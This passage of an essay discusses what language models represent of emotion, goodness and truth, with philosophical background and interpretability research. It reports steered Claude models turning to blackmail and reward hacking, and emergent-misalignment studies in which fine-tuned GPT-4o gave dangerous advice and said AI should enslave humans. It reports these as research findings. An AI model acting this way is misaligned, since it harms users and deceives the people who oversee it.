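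A model can also easily answer the rating questions from knowledge about people. Xu and colleagues explicitly asked how human beings experience each thing, which text describes extensively. A good rating may therefore show that a model can predict what people would say, a useful ability that doesn't require having the experience.

Neither task tests whether a model can tell instances of a concept from non-instances, which is the ability at issue in the vanishing intersections argument. A model could rate "justice" exactly as people do and still misjudge a new court case, or it could judge the case well but list properties that few people would think of.

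### Features inside Gemma 3

If models can rate emotion well but seldom mention it, we might expect their activations to contain information about emotion. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for it in two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features much like those researchers traced in CLIP.

They began with 425 nouns of four kinds: sensory or motor, emotional, social and abstract. For each noun, they used ten sentences that stopped just before it and recorded which features were active at that point. A feature became a candidate if it was regularly active for at least five nouns of one kind. The researchers then ran the models on a different set of nouns and compared each candidate's activity with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8.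 In some cases, it matched people's ratings better than the model's own explicit ratings did.

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to pick the best of many candidate features and to calculate the correlations. The features can also be narrower than the dimensions they track. One "sensory" feature was active mainly for edible things, and one "social" feature mainly for family relations. A feature for food will correlate with ratings of taste and smell without representing sensory experience in general.

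Chlapanis and colleagues also held one feature at a time at a high value while the smaller model listed properties. Social answers rose by 14.7%, inner-state answers by 9.4% and sensory answers by 5.3%, so the features affect what the model lists. The researchers call this only a sanity check, because forcing a model to mention feelings more often doesn't make it mention them for the right nouns.

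### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published the most extensive study of how a model represents emotions, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method in detail. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, conveying each emotion without naming it. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations across the stories about it and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. They then removed whatever also varied in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector for each emotion.

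Claude's emotion vectors differ most along a direction that corresponds closely to valence. An emotion's position along this direction correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of its pleasantness. The direction with the second-most variation correlates at 0.66 with arousal. Psychologists have long used valence and arousal to map human emotions. Similar emotions also form clusters in Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude along the emotion vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed Claude's preferences and made it resort more often to blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). The vectors therefore influence Claude's choices as well as its vocabulary.

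Two replications found similar arrangements in other models, though neither tried steering. Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B before post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Van der Ben and colleagues used two small assistant models and far fewer stories. Their figures below are the best across all layers and two sets of stories.

| Model | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
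|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The evidence is solid for valence but not for arousal. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appears as a separate direction only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the arousal result depended on which model wrote the stories. When Apertus wrote them instead of Gemma, neither model's arousal correlation exceeded 0.21.

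None of this settles whether Claude feels anything. To predict how a story about a grieving widow continues, a model has to represent grief and how it differs from anger or relief. A novelist does the same without grieving. The researchers derived the vectors from stories about characters, and a similar arrangement exists in Gemma 2 before it is trained to be an assistant with its own personality. Much of that arrangement is present in Gemma 2's initial token vectors, before any layer has used the context, and the correlation with valence there is already 0.48. This looks more like knowledge of how people use emotion words than like an emotional state.

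The steering results are better evidence for something like emotion, because they show these representations affecting behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions". Philosophers who define an emotion as a state with the right causes and effects could count the results in favour of emotion in Claude, although many usual effects of fear, such as a racing heart, are missing. Others, who think emotions require a living body, could accept every result and still deny that Claude has emotions. A more ordinary explanation may be that a vector derived from stories about angry characters leads Claude to write and act as an angry character would, as an actor can play anger.

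### Missing experience, post-training or habits of answering

The emotion vectors weaken the explanation that models' property lists contain few inner states because the models lack information about feelings. A more plausible explanation is that people draw on remembered episodes when they list properties. Someone who reads "nightmare" may recall waking up frightened, but a model has no such memory. This fits the shortage of inner states in the models' lists and could also explain why models give sensory answers for different nouns than people do.

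One check by Chlapanis and colleagues fits this explanation too. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing in question. All three then agreed less with people, and Gemini's score fell from 0.26 to 0.16. But the instruction may have led the models to invent unusual scenes. In two pairs of Qwen3 models, the model trained on images also scored lower than its text-only counterpart, by 0.02 in one pair and 0.10 in the other. This is weak evidence against missing experience, since seeing photographs is very different from having a nightmare, and the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

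Post-training is another suspect, because it rewards models for informative and measured answers. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two models before and after it, using the same format for both:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Inner states before | Inner states after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.359 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.411 | 0.369 | 23.9% | 17.1% |

Post-training probably widens the gap between the models and people, but it doesn't create it. Before post-training, both models were more like people but still far from the ceiling, and verbal associations were no rarer. Some of the difference may come from the three worked examples that the untuned models needed to give usable answers. When the examples favoured one category, these models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points.

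The task might also measure habits of answering more than concepts. If a model starts with the most obvious associations, four answers may leave no room for feelings. If such a habit is the cause, changing the wording barely affects it. Asking for twelve answers raised Claude's score from 0.27 to 0.35 but had little effect on the other two models, and the share of answers naming inner states stayed at about half the human share or less. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of brought Claude to 0.34 and Gemini to 0.30 but did not change GPT-5.4's score. Combining the answers of all 21 models gave a score of only 0.39.

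Further training can change a model's answers much more than a new prompt does. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, studied GPT-4o mini, whose ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight initially had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They trained it on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its correlations rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and movement dimensions. Training on Dutch sensory ratings also improved its English ratings, including those for movement, which the Dutch data didn't cover.

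This training attached numbers to words without giving the model any new experience of the world. Since the model also did well on words outside the training set, it must already have had much of the information it needed about them. Its earlier poor ratings had therefore understated its information about the senses. However, training on multiple-choice questions about perception improved the ratings very little, which suggests that what a model learns to express in one format may not carry over to another. For touch, this training raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.53, whereas training on English ratings raised it to 0.83.

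The same method could help explain the property lists. Researchers could train a model on people's lists for some abstract nouns and test it on the rest. People's answers for "nightmare" reveal little about what they would say for "dignity", so a large improvement on new nouns would suggest that the model already contained the relevant information but had not used it. If its lists became more emotional overall but still mentioned feelings for the wrong nouns, a lack of experience would be the more likely explanation.

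## Goodness, and what language models represent of it

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good" can't be defined as "pleasant", or as anything else. His argument doesn't depend on what good things look or sound like, so it is separate from the vanishing intersections argument. It matters for language models because they can predict quite accurately how pleasant people find a word. If "good" meant "pleasant", a model that did this well would already have most of the concept.

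### Moore's open question

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, Moore tries out the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". The proposal has some appeal. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes desires them but doesn't desire to desire them, so his craving doesn't make them good. Moore's objection, which philosophers call the open question argument, runs roughly as follows:

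1. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then "Is what we desire to desire good?" would mean the same as "Is what we desire to desire what we desire to desire?"
2. The second question answers itself. The first doesn't, because someone who understands every word of it can still wonder about the answer.
3. So "good" doesn't mean "what we desire to desire".
4. The same thing happens with "pleasant", "approved of" and every other proposed definition.
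5. So "good" has no definition.

Moore compares "good" with "yellow". A definition, in his sense, lists the parts of something complex, such as a horse, and yellow has no parts. A physicist can say which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word, and nobody would have looked for them without first noticing that yellow looks different from other colours. Moore thinks goodness has no parts either. He accuses philosophers who define it as pleasure of mistaking something that may accompany goodness for goodness itself, and calls this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

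Moore accepts that good things may have something else in common. Perhaps they are all pleasant, just as all yellow things send out a certain kind of light. He thinks ethics should look for such properties, but finding one wouldn't tell us what "good" means. Someone who says that pleasure is good means more than that pleasure is pleasure. So one can accept Moore's argument and still hope to find an invariant feature of good things.

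Moore also thinks that defining "good" would make moral arguments pointless. Suppose one philosopher defines it as "pleasant" and another as "desired". The second may prove that people desire things other than pleasure, but the first can accept this fact about psychology and keep their definition. They might instead be arguing about how most people use the word. Moore finds this an absurd basis for telling anyone how to live, since nobody has a reason to do something just because most people call it "good".

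Moore's comparison of goodness with yellow is less helpful for understanding how people learn the word "good". A child can learn "yellow" without a definition because her eyes respond to yellow things. Moore thinks everyone who asks whether something is good has a "unique object" in mind, but he doesn't identify an ability that could detect goodness the way eyesight detects yellow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that some philosophers build their theories of ethics on the argument while others dismiss it as crudely fallacious. The argument also works equally well, or badly, for "right" and "ought". One weakness is that a correct definition need not be obvious. A pupil who can pick out circles may have to think before agreeing that a circle is all the points at one distance from a centre. The fourth step is also a prediction, because Moore tested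 only a few definitions.

The most influential reply to Moore is that naturalists, who think that moral properties belong to the natural world that science studies, could be right even though "good" has no definition. No one could have worked out from the meaning of "water" that water is H₂O. Before chemists analysed water, whether it was H₂O was as open a question as any of Moore's, yet the two are the same thing. Similarly, goodness could be the same property as, say, producing happiness, even if the two expressions differ in meaning and it takes a long inquiry to find out.

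### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalists who take this route still have to explain what connects the word "good" with one natural property rather than another. In 1988, Richard Boyd argued that the connection is causal, as it is for "water". Roughly, he held that "good" refers to whichever property influences people's use of the word in a way that makes what they say about good things more nearly true of that property over time. As for what kind of property this might be, David Brink suggested that actions and policies are good insofar as they help human beings survive and flourish.

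Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this theory with a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth, an imagined planet where the rivers contain a different chemical from water. Väyrynen describes their case in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "good" much as we do. They use it to praise, to blame and to decide what to do, and they usually try to do what they call good. But suppose that on Earth the property underlying the use of the word is producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to rules one could want everybody to follow.

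| Word | Property behind its use on Earth | Property behind its use on the other planet | Do the speakers seem to disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | being H₂O | being XYZ | no, they are talking about different liquids |
| "good" | producing the most happiness | following rules one could want everybody to follow | yes |

Suppose killing one innocent person would save many lives. A visitor from Earth says it would be good to do it, and a local says it wouldn't. On Boyd's theory, each could be right, because the visitor is talking about one property and the local about another. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result, since the two are having a moral argument. So causes don't fix the reference of "good" the way they fix that of "water".

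*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) makes the same point with Martians, and then with two Harvard philosophers. Putnam described a colleague, identified by Horgan and Timmons as Robert Nozick, who thought it morally wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even on public schools. Putnam thought this view rested on an exaggerated idea of property rights. Both men were clever, well informed and used to examining their own opinions, so more reflection probably would not have brought them to agree. If their uses of moral words were tied to different properties, Boyd's theory would imply that they meant different things by those words and did not really disagree. Horgan and Timmons call such a theory chauvinistic, because it builds one group's moral standards into the meaning of a word that other groups use to challenge those standards.

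Väyrynen replies that the objection overlooks part of Boyd's theory. For "good" to refer to goodness, its users must be in a position to learn more about goodness by reasoning from what they already believe. If people on both planets would eventually agree about ethics by continuing to reason without bias or bad luck, they are probably using "good" to refer to the same property, and Boyd can agree that the visitor and the local were arguing about the same thing. He interprets past disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings in this way, and attributes much of the disagreement to self-interest.

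If the two planets' views would never converge, at most one planet is on course to find out about goodness. Väyrynen argues that the other must then differ in some important respect. The word "good" might play a different role there, or people might start from beliefs too far from the truth or use unreliable methods. In each case, he thinks, it is no longer clear that both planets mean the same thing by "good", and the objection depends on this being clear.

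I find the first half of this reply more convincing than the second. Putnam and Nozick shared a language, a department and most of their methods. If we learned that they would never have agreed, we might conclude that one of them started with badly mistaken beliefs, but few people would conclude that they had never really disagreed. Naturalists could also say, as Väyrynen mentions in passing, that people can disagree without referring to the same property. A couple arguing about whether to move to the coast disagree about what to do, and they could still disagree if each defined "a good place to live" differently.

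### Thick concepts and the outsider

Philosophers call concepts such as good, right and ought thin because they convey very little about what a thing is like, and concepts such as cruel, kind, courageous and tactful thick because they convey a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* also counts terms for evaluating minds and works of art, such as "gullible" and "banal", as thick. Someone who hears that a remark was cruel learns that it was probably meant to hurt, or that the speaker didn't care whether it did, but someone who hears only that it was bad can't tell whether it was cruel, false or a feeble joke.

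John McDowell argued in 1981 that even thick concepts, which we might expect to be much easier to learn from examples, may have no pattern that an outsider could see. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes some cases that Margaret Little uses to support this idea. One can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap isn't being cruel. Little doubts that anyone can say what the cruel acts share, and why the doctor's act is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

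In Simon Kirchin's example about kindness, refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but refusing can be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to give her the chocolate anyway. Further details could keep reversing the verdict, with no obvious limit.

An outsider who does not care whether people are kind or cruel to one another could learn, from a long list of acts described without evaluative words, which ones the locals call cruel. McDowell thinks that she may still be unable to apply the word to new cases, because the acts belong together only from the point of view of someone who cares about what cruelty damages. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. It goes further than the vanishing intersections argument, because it covers every feature that one can describe without evaluative words, including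 causes, intentions and consequences.

The thesis has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel", so a person could understand the word perfectly without knowing of any such pattern. In the strong version, no such pattern exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* points out that someone could still discover a pattern if the weak version is true, and that reflection on concepts alone probably can't establish the strong version. Moore's argument, if it works, supports only the weak version.

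### The case for a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that moral judgments must follow a pattern. They begin with how these judgments change in response to ordinary descriptive information. When we hear that a woman broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. If we then hear that she broke it to save a life, we change our minds, and if we learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back.

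They also argue that people learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply the words to new ones. If right acts had nothing describable in common, the old cases would be no guide to the new ones, and it would be a mystery how people manage. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) reports their complaint that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are.

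Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way. But this guarantees only that right acts could be described by an endless either/or list. Such a list would be as useless to a learner as the one for "good", and it wouldn't explain why any act on it was right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need right acts to share a pattern that is short enough to learn.

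McDowell can answer that the learner contributes part of the pattern. He thinks this happens even in arithmetic. A pupil who has learned to add two continues 996, 998, 1000 with 1002 partly because she shares her teacher's sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Likewise, a child who already minds when others are hurt needs only a few examples to learn what cruelty is, but a learner who minded nothing might not see what the examples have in common.

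This answer explains how people learn, but it also implies that a machine could in theory reach the same verdicts. A child's brain is part of the natural world, so if it reliably judges new acts correctly from descriptions of what happened, it does so by some process that a machine could copy. McDowell would say that the machine's rule might be hopelessly complicated to anyone who didn't share the child's concerns. The two sides may then disagree mostly about whether a rule that makes sense only to someone who shares those concerns counts as a descriptive pattern.

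Some philosophers argue against moral principles by pointing out that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but not if it would humiliate somebody. This variation makes a general pattern harder to find but doesn't rule one out. For example, Kant seems to have thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the act is otherwise permissible, and this rule is general.

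Väyrynen doubts that the dispute is about values. He suspects that many words without moral content also apply to things that we can't group together in other terms. "Painful" may be one, and so may some of biologists' words for the parts of organisms, since the same structure can develop through different processes. Even "red" and "horse" have proved hard to define. If he is right, the cases of cruelty and kindness show only that we can't replace these words with others, which is also true of words that nobody finds mysterious.

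### Learning from teachers and from consequences

Harnad says we learn what is good from parents and other authorities, but he allows that we also "taste" some of it by experiencing the consequences. This experience gives him an answer to the problem of the outsider. A child who has been teased knows what teasing does to a person, so she isn't working from a neutral list of movements and sounds. Learning from consequences works better for thick concepts such as cruelty than for thin ones, because being hurt is close to the centre of what makes an act cruel.

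People learn less from consequences about goodness in general. A boy who steals a biscuit and gets away with it enjoys the biscuit and suffers no penalty. His mother may tell him it was wrong because his sister went without, and if he cares about his sister, he can learn from that consequence too. But Moore's question comes up again, because the boy can still ask whether an act that hurts nobody is always good.

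The teaching has a similar gap. In Harnad's account, learning requires that errors be possible and that someone or something correct them. But parents on Moral Twin Earth would correct a child for saying what parents on Earth would praise, and both children would learn perfectly what they were taught. If the moral disagreement between the planets is real, at least one child was taught the wrong thing.

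### Testing models on new moral cases

A language model looks at first like the outsider in McDowell's example. If it could judge new cases as well as thoughtful people do, without caring about anything, it would seem to have found a pattern that McDowell thought might not exist.

But language models learn from text full of people calling things cruel, explaining why, apologising and making excuses, not from neutral lists. A model may have absorbed much of the evaluative outlook along with the cases, so McDowell could accept its success and keep his view. A fairer test would train a model on text without evaluative language, give it descriptions of acts labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", and see how well it classified unfamiliar kinds of acts. If it did well, that would be strong evidence for Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view.

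Failure would show much less, because the model might be too small, have been trained on too few examples, or lack information about what people feel. Only a long series of failures by models that did well at everything else would begin to suggest that there was no pattern to find.

Existing tests use ordinary models, so they can't settle this dispute, but one bears on it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers. Besides verdicts, it assessed whether respondents identified the morally relevant features of a case, gave them suitable weight and noticed when they needed more information. On the kind of short story researchers usually use, the models generally did better than the non-experts. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did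 significantly worse than the non-experts.

The usual stories leave out almost everything that doesn't matter, so their writers have already partly sorted what matters from what doesn't. McDowell would say that seeing what matters is most of what a moral outlook gives us. Still, the models tested were from 2025 and were also more easily distracted by irrelevant details in other tasks than current models are, so their difficulty may not have been specifically moral.

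### Moral directions

Other researchers look inside models for something that corresponds to good and bad. Schramowski and colleagues (2022), in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do*, studied BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by present standards. They gave it short phrases about actions and found the direction along which BERT's vectors for them varied most. A phrase's position along this direction broadly matched people's opinions about whether one should take the action. The researchers had not trained BERT to make moral judgments, so it must have learned this arrangement from ordinary text. They also used the direction to make another model produce less toxic language.

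The result is now mainly of historical interest. It is also limited because most things that people call wrong are unpleasant to read about, so a direction that separates "murder" from "help a neighbour" may represent valence or politeness rather than moral goodness. One could test this with cases in which they conflict, such as a delightful evening paid for with stolen money, or a painful conversation in which someone admits to a mistake. A direction for moral goodness should rank the painful conversation above the delightful evening.

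In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that correspond to character traits, including evil. They instructed two open models to behave maliciously in some conversations and decently in others, and derived a direction from the difference. Steering a model along it made its answers more malicious. This is better evidence than BERT's arrangement of phrases because it links the direction to the model's behavior. But, as with Claude's emotion vectors, the direction may only make the model play a character, which it could do without any settled view about which acts are wrong.

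### When a narrow lesson spreads

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports accidentally discovered evidence that models connect many kinds of bad conduct. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, sometimes giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, whereas the original model never did.

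In a control experiment, the researchers changed the users' requests so that each one asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code stayed the same, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. So the model was responding to whether writing the code was a betrayal, which depends on what the user wanted and knew, as well as to the code itself. The difference resembles the one between a child who shares a toy willingly and one who hands it over under threat.

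Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training. Of the features that became more active, one had the strongest influence on the bad behaviour. In ordinary text, this feature was most active for the words of morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

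Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied smaller open models trained on harmful advice. They found a direction for misaligned behaviour in one model, and removing that direction from versions trained on other kinds of bad advice also greatly reduced their bad behaviour. So bad medical advice and reckless financial advice appear to change a model in much the same way.

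The same group also tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes in other areas. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards behaving badly in general. Both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful" fit the training examples, but training favoured the broader rule, which required smaller changes to the weights and was apparently easier for the model to represent.

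Models may have a general representation of good and bad. Insecure code, false medical advice and praise for tyrants share no surface feature, but training a model on one affects how it handles the others. Something in the model must connect them, and it seems to be the kind of commonality that, according to the shapelessness thesis, an outsider would struggle to find.

The connection may be looser than that, though. Stories, news and arguments online contain many characters who are bad in several ways at once. A model that has learned that poisoners also tend to lie could generalize from narrow training by playing that sort of character, without representing what makes poisoning and lying wrong. The toxic persona feature fits this explanation well. The experiments also fit a representation of what an AI assistant is not supposed to do, which overlaps with badness but isn't the same. Training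 a model on acts that are wrong but respectable, such as flattering a boss at a colleague's expense, might help to separate these explanations. If the model then became worse in other ways, including ways not typical of stock villains, that would strengthen the case for a general concept of badness.

### Predicting, understanding and being guided

It is easy to confuse three abilities: predicting what people call good, having the concept of good, and being guided by it, so that judging something good makes one more likely to do it. Each can occur without at least one of the others. An anthropologist may predict which foods a community will call unclean without thinking that any food is unclean. A con man can know that it is wrong to rob pensioners and still rob them. A well-trained dog leaves a baby alone without having any moral concepts.

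Researchers can measure prediction by comparing a model's answers with people's. They can look for guidance in what a model does when it has a task to finish and nobody has asked it about ethics. Evidence of the concept itself is much harder to find. Moore's argument suggests one sign of it, which is understanding the question of whether the things everyone calls good really are good. A model can discuss that question, but reformers and philosophers have written so much about it that a good predictor of text could do so without having the concept.

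In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a model not only gives appropriate answers but gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Changing a single detail of a case can partly test this. If a model condemns a lie, it should change its verdict on learning that both people were playing a bluffing game, but not on learning that the liar's name was Susan. Passing many such tests would be fairly good evidence that the model has the concept, but little evidence about guidance, because the con man could pass them too.

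In a study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning model trained on bad answers sometimes described itself, in its written reasoning, as taking on a "bad boy" persona. The model could evidently still classify its conduct as bad while continuing it. So training can change what a model does with its knowledge of good and bad without removing that knowledge.

### Whether the hard part was ever understanding

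People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about which of these achievements is difficult. Much of the argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrated the danger with a story about a genie. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. He forgets to say that she should survive, so the genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. By 2023, GPT-4 would normally have understood what the man wanted, and some people thought that MIRI should become more optimistic.

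MIRI's researchers answered that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, but doubted that anyone could make it care about them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepts this but says that it leaves out a third problem, which is specifying human values in a form that developers can inspect and use. An AI's understanding isn't enough for this, because the AI might lie about human values or keep quiet. Barnett quotes earlier writing from MIRI that treats specification as difficult, largely because human values are so complicated. He argues that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving this problem, because one could describe an outcome and get a sensible answer about whether it was good. He says this doesn't show that GPT-4 cared about human values.

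Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the hard part of specification had always been identifying something that would still be worth having if a very powerful system pursued it as far as possible, not answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person. People's approval is a poor guide to that, because such a system could find outcomes that look wonderful to the people judging them but are terrible. Barnett answered that if ordinary people can identify what is worth pursuing, perhaps after discussing it together, models could soon do so nearly as well. Soares thought people can't identify it directly either, though careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by having the system work out what they would want on reflection.

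I think Barnett was right about everyday cases. A system that can tell why the man wanted his mother out of the building has learned a great deal that MIRI's early examples made sound hard to convey. But he is mainly describing very good predictions of what people call good, and Soares was asking about cases where those predictions differ from what is good. Answers to familiar moral questions can't show how large the difference is, because a model that tracks approval and a model that tracks goodness would usually answer them the same way. Neither kind of model is bound to act on its answers, since training on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o behave far worse.

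## Truth, and what language models represent of it

People can look at a good drawing or a beautiful face, but they call statements and beliefs true. A written statement is visible too, but its appearance doesn't show whether it is true. The words "The sun has risen" on a card look the same at noon, when they are true, as at midnight, when they are false.

Gottlob Frege made a similar point in a 1918 essay, *The Thought*. Someone who watches the sunrise sees the sun and judges from this that it has risen. But neither the fact that it has risen nor the truth of her judgement is an object that sends light to her eyes. Frege concluded that truth isn't a property that anyone perceives. He also thought that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". In a 1915 note, he wrote that the word "true" "seems devoid of content". Sluga, in *Frege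 on Truth and the Imperfection of Language*, finds this puzzling, because Frege also thought that the content of "true" was what made his conception of logic distinctive.

### Tarski's schema and the liar

In 1933, Alfred Tarski proposed a condition that any definition of truth should meet. It should imply every sentence of the following kind:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

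In "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the left side mentions a sentence and the right side uses it. Anyone who understands the sentence can learn from this what would make it true. But the condition is different for each sentence. "Snow is white" depends on snow, "Seven is prime" on a number and "Caesar was murdered" on what happened to Caesar, so the schema makes it easy to see why true statements might have nothing in common except being true.

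The schema leads to a contradiction in any language in which "true" can apply to all of that language's sentences. The contradiction arises from sentences such as L, defined as "L is not true".

1. By the schema, L is true if and only if L is not true.
2. If L is true, it follows that L is not true.
3. If L is not true, it follows that L is true.

Forbidding sentences to mention themselves doesn't solve the problem. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about sentences. Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(*n*) that held for exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Gödel's method would then yield a sentence L, with code number *l*, equivalent to "not True(*l*)". Since the formula picks out the true sentences, L would also be equivalent to True(*l*). This is a contradiction, so no such formula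 exists. Tarski's theorem generalises the result to any language rich enough to describe its own sentences in this way.

Tarski's solution was to define truth for a language in a second, richer language. English speakers have no richer language to move to, and they manage mostly by avoiding liar sentences.

Tarski's theorem also implies that no computer program can correctly sort all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false. Arithmetic can describe every procedure that a computer can carry out, so a description of such a program would define truth for arithmetic within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. A program could still be right about every statement anyone asks about.

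### Truth without a feature to detect

Philosophers called deflationists think there is little more to truth than the schema. On their view, "true" is a convenient device with two main uses. It lets us endorse what somebody has said without repeating it, as when a friend complains at length about the landlord and you answer "That's true". It also lets us generalise. A juror can believe that everything the witness said is true even if she has forgotten half of it. Without the word "true", she would need an endless sentence to express that belief: if the witness said that the door was open, then the door was open, and if the witness said that it was raining, then it was raining, and so on for everything a witness could say.

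If deflationists are right, people can learn the word "true" even if true statements have no shared feature. A juror checks a witness's statement that the door was open by finding out about the door, not by examining the statement for a sign of truth. On this view, a child would have the concept of truth once she could infer "It's true that the biscuits are in the tin" from "The biscuits are in the tin", and vice versa, and could do the same with other statements.

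The philosopher Michael Dummett objected in 1959 that this leaves out the point of the concept, and he compared truth with winning. Someone could learn exactly which positions count as a win in chess without learning that players try to win, and they wouldn't understand what winning is. Likewise, the schema leaves out the fact that people try to believe and assert what is true. A deflationist can answer that this aim is only another generalisation: people try to assert that the door was open only if it was open, that it was raining only if it was raining, and so on. This answer covers what people aim at, but a child who had learned only to exchange one sentence for the other still wouldn't know why people mind being lied to.

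### Truth as a successful match

*Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) offers a rival account, in which there is something to detect in the person checking the statement. Suppose someone hears "There's a balloon above a cloud outside". She simulates the scene, then looks out of the window and tries to map the simulation onto what she sees. If the mapping succeeds, she may say that the statement is true, and if it fails, that it's false. After many such episodes with different contents, she can simulate the experience of a successful match. Barsalou takes this to be the core of the everyday concept of truth, and sets aside its formal senses.

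The account explains how children could begin to learn the word "true". An infant who expects milk and gets it, or doesn't, goes through the relevant sequence of events long before anyone says the word to her. The account also connects truth with other concepts, such as anger, which involves a similar mismatch between how someone wants things to be and how they are, together with strong feelings and an urge to act.

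In commentaries published with the article, several critics argued that this is not a concept of truth. Fred Adams and Kenneth Campbell thought it was a concept of matching. A man who calls up his idea of a fork and then sees a fork has also found a match, but he needn't have thought about truth. Robert Mitchell and Catherine Clement said that Barsalou had described how people who already have a notion of truth decide whether something is true. Barsalou replied that ordinary matching compares two things of the same sort, such as two birds, whereas here one of the two is a mental simulation that is supposed to be about the other. This distinguishes truth from resemblance. But the distinction depends largely on the phrase "supposed to be about", and a child who understands that a thought can be about a situation and be correct is already close to having the concept of truth.

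Mark Siebel's objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone mistakes a horse for a donkey. Her simulation of a donkey matches what she sees, but it isn't true that the animal is a donkey. Siebel concluded that people who learned "true" in Barsalou's way would have a concept of agreement with their own impressions, not with the facts. Barsalou accepted that she would believe it was a donkey, and proposed adding experiences of being corrected, such as taking a closer look or hearing from somebody who knows horses. From these experiences, she can learn that a match may be overturned. But the animal is a horse even if she walks on and nobody corrects her, and it isn't clear which experience could teach her that.

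Statements about the past raise the same difficulty. A person can compare a claim about yesterday's lunch with her memory. The claim that it rained on the site of London exactly 3,000 years ago is also either true or false, but nobody remembers and there is nothing left to look at. Barsalou could say that people imagine an observer who was there and whose expectation of rain matched what she saw, but that match can't explain what makes the claim true, because it would itself be a result of the rain.

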